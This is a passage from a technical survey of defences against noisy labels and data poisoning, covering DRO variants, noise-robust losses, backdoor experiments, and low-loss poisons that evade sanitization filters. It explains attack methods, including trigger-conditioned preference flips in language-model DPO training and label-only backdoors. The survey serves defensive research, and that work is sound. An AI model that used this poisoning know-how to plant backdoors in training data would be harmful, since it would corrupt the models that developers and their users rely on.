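Zhai and colleagues developed DORO after DRO performed badly on real data. They first tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training records. They measured average accuracy and the lowest accuracy among four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. CVaR and χ²-DRO did worse than ordinary training on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even as their training losses fell steadily.

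To test whether outliers were responsible, the researchers removed 200 records in each of five rounds of iterative trimming. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

The label-flipping test is stronger evidence than the removal test because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. In the removal test, they discarded a fifth of the records solely because they had high losses, and some of those were probably correct but unusual.

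#### Results on larger datasets

The larger tests used CelebA (162,770 photographs of faces, labelled by hair colour) and CivilComments (269,038 online comments, labelled as toxic or not). Each had 16 predefined groups. The table shows the percentage test accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.83 | 53.94 | 64.62 |
| CVaR | 68.22 | 66.44 | 63.90 |
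| CVaR with DORO | 69.11 | 72.17 | 68.00 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.32 | 67.76 | 65.55 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.22 | 68.33 | 67.19 |

DORO improved the worst-group accuracy of both DRO methods on every dataset, though some gains are smaller than the uncertainty. On CelebA, for example, χ²-DRO's worst-group accuracy rose by 0.57 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±3.2 points before and ±1.8 after. Zhai and colleagues also claim a consistent improvement in average accuracy, but for χ²-DRO on CelebA the average fell from 83.85% to 82.18%. Ordinary training averaged 95.01% on CelebA, so protecting the worst group lowered average accuracy by more than ten points.

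DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

These experiments provide limited evidence about poisoning for two reasons. The outliers were natural errors or random label flips, so no attacker had tried to make them hard to detect. The researchers also chose the best model using validation data with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without those labels and found none satisfactory.

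#### A cluster that DORO keeps

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows how DORO can discard the wrong examples. The paper uses DORO to estimate a mean, with $\beta$ set to 1, which reduces DORO to trimming. Suppose clean examples have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker replaces 10% of the examples with copies of one point at distance 10 from the origin. Most clean points are also about 10 from the origin, so the poisons do not look extreme.

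The ordinary mean moves 1 unit towards the poisons. The squared distance from this shifted mean is 81 for a poison and about 101 for a typical clean point. DORO therefore discards clean points and keeps all the poisons, and the next estimate moves to about 1.1. The error grows with more features, since the attacker can place the poisons farther away without making them look unusual.

### Two methods with proven error bounds

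*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that allows for two kinds of damage to the training data. All examples may have moved slightly, by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$, and an attacker may have replaced a fraction $\alpha$ of them with arbitrary data.

Ordinary Wasserstein DRO can't handle the replaced examples, because even a few distant outliers greatly increase the distance between the clean and observed data. The 2023 method uses a modified distance, $W^\alpha$, which ignores the fraction $\alpha$ of the data that contributes most to the distance. It then solves

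$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{G},\; W^{\alpha}(\hat P,\, Q) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the distributions that the defender considers plausible for clean data. One choice is the set of all distributions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. With that class, the resulting model's mean loss on clean data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times

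$$L\,\big(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\alpha}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $L$ limits how fast the best model's loss can change as an example moves. With 1,000 features and 1% contamination, $\sqrt{d\alpha}$ is about 3.2. If the defender can assume that extreme values are as rare as in a normal distribution, the corresponding term falls to about 0.32. A stronger assumption about the clean data thus reduces the bound on the attacker's damage roughly tenfold, leaving constants aside. Nietert and colleagues also prove that if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features, the number of combinations can replace $d$.

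The 2025 paper by Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas treats the poisoning and the later shift as separate events. An attacker inspects the clean training examples and replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of them. After training, the model is applied to a distribution up to a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ from the clean one. The learner tries to minimise the worst-case loss over those later distributions, using only the poisoned data.

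Their solution applies to linear models with convex losses whose slope is at most $\zeta$, such as logistic regression. For these models, the worst shift in the inputs adds exactly $\rho\zeta\|\theta\|$ to the mean loss, so a penalty on large coefficients accounts for the shift. To handle the poisons, the algorithm replaces the ordinary average over training examples in each coefficient update with a robust one. It computes this robust average by repeatedly finding the direction in which the data vary most and reducing the weight of the points farthest out in that direction.

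If the clean inputs have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error in the worst-case loss is at most a constant times $\sigma\zeta\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\theta^*$ is the best solution. The bound does not depend on the number of features, although the required sample size grows with that number. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels. It does not cover neural networks.

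Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas argue that the 2023 method is better suited to outliers in the test data than to poisons in the training data. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero and the limit on the clean data's variance is relaxed, its practical version becomes CVaR over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the training set, which discards the best-fitting examples and keeps the outliers. The argument applies to a defender who knows very little about the clean data, whereas Nietert and colleagues build the variance limit into their objective and rely on it for their bounds.

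### Telling a minority from a set of poisons

Suppose that 5% of the records in a loan dataset describe farmers with low recorded incomes who always repay. The farmers may be real, or a fraudster may have invented the records so that the bank's model will approve people like him. The dataset is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the data produces the same model with the same losses. Whether that model approves or rejects such applicants, it is wrong in one of the two cases.

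DRO leans towards believing the records and trimming towards rejecting them. A method that combines the two still needs information from outside the data to decide. The methods covered so far make these assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed loss, or tilted loss with $t<0$ | Poisons fit worse than clean examples | It suppresses rare groups and keeps poisons |
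| CVaR, χ²-DRO, or tilted loss with $t>0$ | The worst-fitting examples are genuine | It concentrates on wrong labels and poisons |
| DORO | Poisons fit worse than rare groups, and the defender can guess their share | It drops the rare group and concentrates on the poisons |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Clean data belong to a known class, and the best model's loss changes slowly | The error bound fails |
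| The 2025 method for linear models | Clean inputs have limited variance, and the loss is convex with limited slope | The error bound fails |

A limit on variance limits the average error from a wrong decision about the farmers, although we can't tell from it whether they are real. A small group with a share $g$ of the data, at distance $D$ from the rest, adds about $gD^2$ to the variance. If the clean variance is at most $\sigma^2$, a genuine group can be at most about $\sigma/\sqrt{g}$ away. Removing it moves the overall mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{g}$, which is where the $\sqrt{\alpha}$ in the bounds comes from. This shift is small as an average over all applicants, but the model could still be wrong about every farmer.

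Zhai and colleagues offer DORO as a positive answer to a question that Hashimoto and colleagues raised in 2018: can an algorithm be fair to unlabelled groups and robust to outliers at the same time? Their theorem assumes that the root mean square of the clean losses is at most $\sigma$ for every setting of the parameters. If the smallest group has share $\beta$, then

$$\text{worst group's mean loss} \;\le\; \max\Big\{\,3 \times \text{DORO loss},\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\,\Big\}.$$

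However, the assumption about $\sigma$ already implies that no group's mean loss exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$. The second term in the theorem is smaller than this bound only if $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is below $\beta/9$, so the guarantee adds nothing unless the number of poisons is less than about a ninth of the size of the smallest group. On CelebA the smallest group was about 0.8% of the data, and Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the examples are noise. If they are right, the theorem does not explain DORO's improvement on CelebA.

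Group labels can supply some of the missing information. Li, Beirami and colleagues propose a version of their loss with separate tilts within and across groups. A negative tilt within each group suppresses examples that fit badly compared with the rest of the group, and a positive tilt across groups gives more weight to groups that fit badly as a whole. This can protect the farmers from ordinary data errors. But if an attacker adds 250 false farmers to a dataset with 50 real ones, five sixths of the group is false. The negative tilt may then suppress the real farmers, while the positive tilt gives the group extra weight whenever the model fits it badly.

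## Loss functions borrowed from learning with wrong labels

The methods described so far weight each example by comparing its loss with the losses of the others. A simpler option is to change the per-example loss itself, so that an example's influence depends only on how well the model already fits it. Researchers designed these noise-robust losses to handle careless annotation, not attacks. They are easy to adopt because the developer replaces one formula and does not have to guess what fraction of the data is contaminated.

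### Why wrong labels dominate cross-entropy

The usual loss, $-\ln p$ for a training label with probability $p$, is called cross-entropy. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\ln p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

In the batch of ten, the factor $1/p$ is 1.1 for a common breed, 5 for a rare one and 20 for the dog that the annotator labelled "cat". Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that this emphasis on badly fitted examples is useful when the labels are correct, because the model still has to learn them. It leads to overfitting when the labels are wrong.

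A network computes a raw score for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of the training label, and its gradient with respect to that score has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.10 for a common breed and 0.95 for the mislabelled dog, which alone supplies 30% of the sum of these magnitudes over the batch. The magnitude for the mislabelled dog stays close to its maximum of 1 until the model begins to fit the wrong label.

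### A loss that random errors do not bias

Mean absolute error (MAE) adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the training label and 0 for every other class. The total is $2-2p$. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this loss tolerates a large share of random label errors. Their proof needs only one property, which they call symmetry. If $L_j$ is the loss that the model would incur on an input if its label were $j$, then the sum over all $k$ classes must be the same constant whatever the model predicts:

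$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j = C.$$

MAE satisfies this condition because the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(2-2p_j) = 2k-2.$$

Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and that all $k-1$ wrong labels are equally likely. For an input with true label $y$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}L_j = (1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{k-1}(C-L_y) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)L_y + \frac{\eta\, C}{k-1}.$$

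The last term does not depend on the model. If $\eta < (k-1)/k$, the factor in front of $L_y$ is positive, so the same model minimises the expected loss on noisy labels and on clean labels. The limit is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten.

Cross-entropy does not meet the condition. With two classes, its losses for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 if the model gives each class a probability of 50%, and 3.93 if the model gives one class 98%. Random label errors therefore add to a confident model's loss even when its predictions are right.

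In the 2017 experiments, a small network trained on MNIST with 60% uniform label noise reached a test accuracy of 58.9% with cross-entropy and 98.0% with MAE. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 30.8% and 53.3%.

The theorem concerns the average over all the labels that the noise could have produced, but a training set contains only one label per image. This limitation matters for large networks because they can memorise every label, right or wrong, which gives a training loss of zero under MAE as well as under cross-entropy. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

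MAE also trains slowly. Its gradient with respect to the label's score has size $2p(1-p)$, which is small for every example at the start of training because $p$ is small. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each about 1%, so the gradient's size is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on clean images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With MAE, its test accuracy peaked at 38.29% in 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), while with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven. The CIFAR-10 result above also reversed with their deeper network, which reached 74.1% with cross-entropy and 64.2% with MAE at 60% noise. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the symmetry condition itself, which it considers too strict for a loss that is easy to optimise.

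### Compromises between cross-entropy and MAE

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy (GCE) has a setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it is $1-p$, half of MAE. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_q = -p^{\,q-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = p^q\Big(-\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta\, p\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy gradient. GCE therefore multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$, which is close to 1 for an example that the model fits well and close to 0 for one that it fits badly. With $q=0.7$, the value that Zhang and Sabuncu used in most experiments, the batch of ten looks like this:

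| Examples | Multiplier $p^{0.7}$ | Share of the force, cross-entropy | Share of the force, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common clean | 0.93 | 19% | 46% |
| Two rare clean | 0.32 | 50% | 43% |
| One mislabelled | 0.12 | 30% | 10% |
| One backdoored | 0.99 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) removes most of the annotator's influence and preserves more of the rare breeds' influence than trimming three examples would. However, the backdoored photograph keeps a larger fraction of its gradient than any other example, because the model has already learned to associate the yellow square with the photograph's label.

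The truncated loss stays constant once $p$ falls below a threshold, so examples below it have no gradient. This amounts to trimming by a fixed loss instead of a fixed fraction. Zhang and Sabuncu set the threshold at 0.5. Few examples have a $p$ that high at the start of training, so they trained on all the data for the first 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, then reselected the examples every ten epochs. In the batch of ten, the truncated loss drops the mislabelled dog and both rare breeds.

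Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add the two losses instead of interpolating between them. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the label as the truth and measures the prediction against it. Their extra term, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the two roles. That requires the logarithm of 0 for every class other than the label, so they replace it with a negative constant $A$. The extra term then equals $-A(1-p)$, which is exactly MAE when $A=-2$. The full loss is

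$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -a\ln p + b\,|A|\,(1-p),$$

and by the same derivation as for GCE, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $a + b|A|p$. With the CIFAR-10 settings ($a=0.1$, $b=1$, $A=-4$), the multiplier is 0.3 for the mislabelled dog, 0.9 for a rare breed and 4.0 for the backdoored photograph. Despite its name, the combined loss does not satisfy the symmetry condition; only the reverse term does.

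Wang and colleagues noticed that wrong labels reduce accuracy far more for some classes than for others. With 40% random label errors on CIFAR-10, a model trained with cross-entropy reached about 60% accuracy on one hard class and over 90% on an easy one. Their loss narrowed the range to 75–95%. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs of which only about 62% are labelled correctly, their loss reached 71.02% accuracy, compared with 68.80% for cross-entropy and 69.75% for GCE.

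Later comparisons did not always confirm this ranking. In *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that GCE reached 61.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, against 43.0% for symmetric cross-entropy and 43.8% for cross-entropy. The 2026 paper on symmetrization continues work on these losses with a general method for making any loss symmetric, including GCE, and tests it on uniform, class-dependent and natural label noise.

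### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one, but it can learn the pattern in an attacker's consistent errors.

Experiments on class-dependent noise show how much this matters even without an attacker. Researchers relabel trucks as cars, for example, or swap cats and dogs. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at a 40% noise rate.

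| Experiment | Uniform, cross-entropy | Uniform, GCE | Class-dependent, cross-entropy | Class-dependent, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sabuncu | 81.88 | 87.13 | 80.11 | 76.74 |
| Wang and colleagues | 78.70 | 82.42 | 78.51 | 75.32 |
| Li, Xia and colleagues | 67.85 | 87.33 | 74.98 | 58.79 |

In all three, GCE beats cross-entropy on scattered errors but does worse on consistent ones. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that networks become confident in the wrong labels when the confused classes look alike. GCE then gives those labels a high weight because their $p$ is high. Their truncated loss did better, at 82.28%, and so did symmetric cross-entropy in Wang and colleagues' test, at 80.64%.

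A backdoor attack mislabels images even more consistently. Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to noise rates that vary from input to input, but the rate must stay below $(k-1)/k$ for every input. Among images with the attacker's trigger, the attacker may have chosen every label, in which case the noise rate is 100% and the theorem doesn't apply, even though these images are only 0.2% of the dataset.

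Li, Xia and colleagues derive what a sufficiently flexible model predicts when it minimises GCE exactly. If a share $\pi_j$ of the labels for some kind of input is $j$, the model gives class $j$ a probability proportional to $\pi_j^{1/(1-q)}$. For a 60:40 split and $q=0.7$, the probabilities are 79% and 21%, so GCE exaggerates the majority label's share. For images with the trigger, the majority label is the attacker's, and the model predicts it with certainty at every $q$. If GCE stops a backdoor, it must be because training ends before the model reaches this minimum.

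Before the model has learned the trigger, the backdoored photograph has a low $p$ and a multiplier near 0.12. If the model first becomes confident about dogs in general, the multiplier shrinks further and the model may never learn the trigger. If it learns the trigger first, $p$ and the multiplier both rise. The honeypot defence relies on the second outcome, using GCE to get a small auxiliary classifier to learn the backdoor.

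These losses are even less likely to down-weight clean-label poisons. The Labrador photographs in *Witches' Brew* have correct labels, so a model that recognises Labradors gives them a high $p$, and their multiplier is near 1.

### Dynamics-aware loss and its backdoor test

Li, Xia and colleagues, like iterative trimming, rely on networks' tendency to fit most clean examples before they memorise wrong labels. A fixed $q$ suits only one of these phases. Their dynamics-aware loss (DAL) is GCE with a $q$ that rises steadily during training, from 0.8 on CIFAR-10 or 0.6 on CIFAR-100 to 1.5. The lower $q$ early on lets the model learn quickly. Once $q$ exceeds 1, the loss favours well-fitted examples even more strongly than MAE does. At $q=1.5$, the mislabelled dog in the batch of ten would keep 1% of its cross-entropy gradient and the backdoored photograph 97%. From that point DAL also adds a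 term that makes the model more confident in the class it currently ranks first.

The 2023 paper is mainly about label noise, but it includes one backdoor experiment. Li, Xia and colleagues added a trigger to 100 randomly chosen training images, 0.2% of the dataset, and changed their labels to a target class. They used two triggers, a local one confined to part of the image and a global one. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the attack success rate.

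| Dataset | Loss | Clean accuracy, local | Attack success, local | Clean accuracy, global | Attack success, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.39 | 99.91 ± 0.03 | 93.46 | 68.16 ± 2.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | GCE | 92.41 | 0.68 ± 0.71 | 92.37 | 38.55 ± 2.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAL | 92.42 | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 92.33 | 29.50 ± 1.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 73.95 | 96.07 ± 0.81 | 73.99 | 49.36 ± 2.09 |
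| CIFAR-100 | GCE | 71.32 | 98.84 ± 0.73 | 71.81 | 29.45 ± 4.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAL | 72.06 | 0.40 ± 0.35 | 72.18 | 16.95 ± 7.75 |

DAL stopped the local trigger on both datasets but lowered clean accuracy by one to two percentage points. It only weakened the global trigger, which still worked on 17% to 30% of the test images.

GCE blocked the local trigger almost completely on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. We would expect such an all-or-nothing result if the outcome depends on whether the model learns the trigger or the ordinary classes first. CIFAR-100 favours the attacker here because it has only 500 training images per class, so 100 poisons make up about a sixth of the images with the target label, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10. The value of $q$ may also have contributed. The paper does not give it for this test, but in its label-noise experiments the best $q$ was 0.9 on CIFAR-10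 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100.

Li, Xia and colleagues argue that DAL works because there are so few poisons that the network learns the trigger late, when $q$ is already high. This conflicts with the 2021 finding that backdoored examples typically have a lower training loss than clean ones. The experiment covers only two triggers at one contamination fraction, with no clean-label poisons and no adaptive attack. An obvious adaptive attack would use a trigger that the network learns in the first few epochs, while $q$ is still low. With the paper's label-noise settings on CIFAR-10, $q$ does not pass 1 until about epoch 43 of 150.

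### An attack that changes only labels

Triggers of that kind exist. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, describe an attacker who works as an annotator and can change labels but not images. Such an attack should suit noise-robust training well, since every poison is an ordinary photograph with a wrong label. It has three steps:

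1. The attacker trains a generative network to find a variation that occurs naturally within classes, such as a particular background colour.
2. They relabel the images outside the target class that show this variation most strongly.
3. After the victim has trained the model, they use the generative network to add the variation to any image they want misclassified.

On CIFAR-10, relabelling 1% of the images outside the target class gave the attack a 100% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The attack succeeded almost every time after four epochs of training, while BadNets took 11 epochs to do the same.

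Xu and colleagues then trained models with five methods for noisy labels, and none was an effective defence. They suggest that these wrong labels are "misleading knowledge rather than random noise". CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's probabilities to look for label errors, also failed to isolate the poisons, because the model was at least as confident in the labels of many poisoned images as in those of clean ones.

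The five methods did not include GCE, symmetric cross-entropy or DAL. One of them was self-paced learning, which trains on low-loss examples first, and Zhang and Sabuncu describe their procedure for truncated GCE as similar to it. The failure of self-paced learning is therefore some evidence against truncated GCE. DAL might also fail, because its $q$ has hardly changed after four epochs.

### Robust losses as one part of a defence

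Some backdoor defences use a noise-robust loss for only part of training. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) first trains most of the network without labels, so that the network cannot connect the trigger with the attacker's label. It then introduces the labels, using symmetric cross-entropy. Replacing that loss with GCE or another robust loss made little difference. The defence also worked against a clean-label attack, which the paper attributes to the training without labels.

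*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) defends text classifiers by training a second model alongside the main one to capture the trigger. Symmetric cross-entropy is one of three options for handling the wrong labels that remain, a step the paper finds essential for maintaining accuracy on clean text. In both defences, a component other than the loss function separates the trigger from the label.

### Flipped preferences in language-model training

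Developers also fine-tune language models on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred. An attacker among the annotators can flip these labels. A common fine-tuning method, direct preference optimization (DPO), again minimises $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference.

Robust DPO corrects for random flips at a known rate $\eta$. If $L$ is the DPO loss for the recorded preference and $L'$ the loss for the opposite one, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

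$$\frac{(1-\eta)L-\eta L'}{1-2\eta}.$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the true preferences. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

A loss can be unbiased on average without giving doubtful pairs less weight. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compares the weights that several methods give to a pair's gradient. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, uses a separate flip rate for each pair. The last two columns of the table evaluate the formulas at a flip rate of 10%, for a pair that the model fits badly and for one that it fits well.

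| Method | Weight on the gradient | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | $1-p-\eta$ | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | $1-p+\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}$ | 1.075 | 0.145 |
| FA-DPO | $\frac{(1-2\eta)p}{(1-2\eta)p+\eta}\,(1-p)$ | 0.27 | 0.018 |

Robust DPO increases every pair's weight by the same amount, even if the pair is flipped. FA-DPO behaves more like GCE. It keeps 29% of the DPO weight for the badly fitted pair and 89% for the well-fitted one, which could be a backdoor that the model has already learned. Conservative DPO is the only method that can lower the model's confidence in a well-fitted pair. Its weight turns negative once $p$ exceeds 0.9, so it limits confidence in the attacker's preference but doesn't reverse the preference.

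*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends the symmetry condition to preference data and proves robustness for flip rates below one half. An attacker who flips labels only on pairs whose prompt contains a trigger can keep the overall rate far below that limit while flipping every label from which the model learns how to respond to the trigger.

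## Poisons made to have low loss

Trimmed losses, negative tilts and noise-robust losses do not remove or down-weight an example that the model fits well. An attacker who knows this can look for poisons that damage the model while keeping their loss below the level that triggers the defence.

Making harmful poisons with low loss is easier than it sounds. A harmful poison usually has a noticeable loss under a model fitted only to clean data, because training on an example that the model already fits perfectly doesn't change the model. But the defender doesn't have that model, and a filter normally computes losses under one trained on the poisoned data, which has already shifted to fit the poisons.

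Suppose a noisy sensor gives seven genuine readings of 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and an attacker adds three false readings of 12.5. The genuine mean is 10, and the mean of all ten readings is 10.75. The false readings are closer to 10 than the genuine 7 and 13, so they don't look extreme. A defender who knows there are three false readings uses least trimmed squares to keep the seven readings that fit best. This discards 7, 8 and 9 and keeps all three false readings. The estimate becomes 11.93, so the defence has increased the error from 0.75 to 1.93, even though only 30% of the readings are false, which is well below one half.

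### Attacks that pass five filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the 2018 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, describes availability attacks on linear classifiers whose owners filter the data first. The classifier is a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, this is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x\big).$$

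The loss is zero once an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin. Before training, the defender discards the 5% of each class that look most anomalous according to one of five measures:

- the distance from the mean of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class means (the "slab" filter);
- the loss under a model trained on all the data;
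- the distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data;
- the distance from the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but has to prepare for all five filters. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against the same poisons and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the test error under every filter.

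Koh and colleagues also put many poisons in nearly the same place. Each poison then has close neighbours, and the subspace is more likely to include them. Fitting a cluster also reduces the total training loss more than fitting one isolated point, so the poisons' loss tends to fall. Koh and colleagues prove that this clustering need not weaken the attack. If the filter accepts points in a fixed convex region for each class, the attacker can use copies of two points, one in each class, to produce any parameters that another set of poisons could produce. Deleting duplicates doesn't stop the attack, since a little random noise makes the copies differ.

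Clustered poisons do not evade the two filters that use class means, because a few poisons hardly move a mean. To evade these filters, the attacker searches only among points that the filter would accept.

The loss filter is harder to write as a restriction because the losses depend on the model that the poisons produce. If the attacker required low loss under the current model at every step, the poisons could never move the model far. Koh and colleagues therefore choose the destination first. They look for decoy parameters $\theta_d$, which give a high error on test data but still fit the clean training data tolerably well. They then look for poisons that satisfy two conditions. Leaving aside the penalty on large coefficients, these are

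$$(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_d) + \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta_d) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(\theta_d; x, y) < \tau \;\text{ for every poison.}$$

The equation makes the poisons' gradient cancel the clean data's gradient at $\theta_d$, so training stops there. The inequality keeps each poison's loss under the resulting model below the filter's threshold $\tau$. The attack need not reach $\theta_d$ exactly. Aiming for a very harmful model that it could not reach sometimes did more damage than reaching a less harmful one.

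These conditions are compatible under the hinge loss, even though examples with low loss usually have small gradients. The gradient of the hinge loss is $-yx$ whenever the loss is positive, however small, so a poison just inside the margin affects the update as much as one that the model gets badly wrong.

The next table gives the clean test error and the highest error the attacks reached when poisons made up 2.9% of the training data, or three for every 100 clean examples.

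| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive and negative reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

Adding one poison per 100 clean emails raised the error on Enron to 13%. The attack that uses decoy parameters took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17% on Enron, while an attack that improves the poisons by gradient steps took 286 minutes.

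The loss filter reduced the damage from the slower attack on Enron by a few percentage points. That attack relied on clustering alone to keep the loss low, and its word counts had to be rounded to whole numbers, which sometimes gave a poison a high loss. The limit on distance from the class mean mattered far more, since without it an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The filters based on neighbours and on the subspace contributed almost nothing.

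A defender might respond by penalising large coefficients more heavily, so that no example can change the model much. Koh and colleagues warn that this can make the attack more damaging, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisons, and those it can't fit continue to influence it.

### What a bound on the worst attack can promise

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate a limit on the damage that any set of poisons can do if it passes a given filter. An experiment can show only whether particular attacks succeed.

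Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the region that the filter accepts and $r$ the number of poisons per clean example. For any parameters $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + r \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss, $L_{\text{clean}} + r\,L_{\text{poison}}$. Losses can't be negative, so the clean loss at $\hat\theta$ is at most the total there. That total is no higher than the total at any other $\theta$, which in turn cannot exceed $U(\theta)$. It follows that

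$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta) \le U(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

To get a useful bound, the designer therefore needs only one model that fits the clean data well and is at least a tolerable fit for everything the filter would accept. Suppose such a model has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any accepted example. With 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, the bound is $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 9% of the clean examples can be misclassified.

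The 2017 algorithm looks for this model by repeatedly finding the accepted example with the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce it. The examples it finds also form an attack. On the two image datasets, the loss from this attack nearly equalled the bound, so the bound could hardly be lower. Although the algorithm chose each poison for its high loss, the poisons ended up with low loss because the trained model fitted them almost perfectly, except when there were very few of them.

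Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class means, which an attacker cannot alter. With 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, they certified a test error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The worst attack they found produced a test error of 4%. The IMDB review classifier was much more vulnerable, and three poisons per 100 clean reviews raised its error from 12% to 23%. IMDB has many irrelevant features, which give the attacker many ways to make poisons that the filter accepts.

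A real defender has to estimate the class means from the poisoned data. In an attack with 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, the poisons moved the estimated means, which rotated the line the slab filter uses, so the filter accepted points far on the wrong side. The attack raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. With at most five poisons per 100 clean examples, the bounds for both datasets remained low.

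A loss filter has the same weakness, because its losses come from a model trained on the poisoned data. Koh and colleagues note that with a linear classifier, this filter works much like the slab filter, except that training determines the direction along which it measures distance. The 2017 certificates do not cover this kind of loss filter.

The bounds also require a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. They assume that training and test losses are close and that the filter does not remove important clean examples. Calculating them requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend them for comparing defences at the design stage, not as guarantees for a deployed model. The bounds limit only the average error on ordinary inputs. A model with a perfect backdoor can easily satisfy such a bound because its loss on clean data is low.

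### Stealthy poisons in regression

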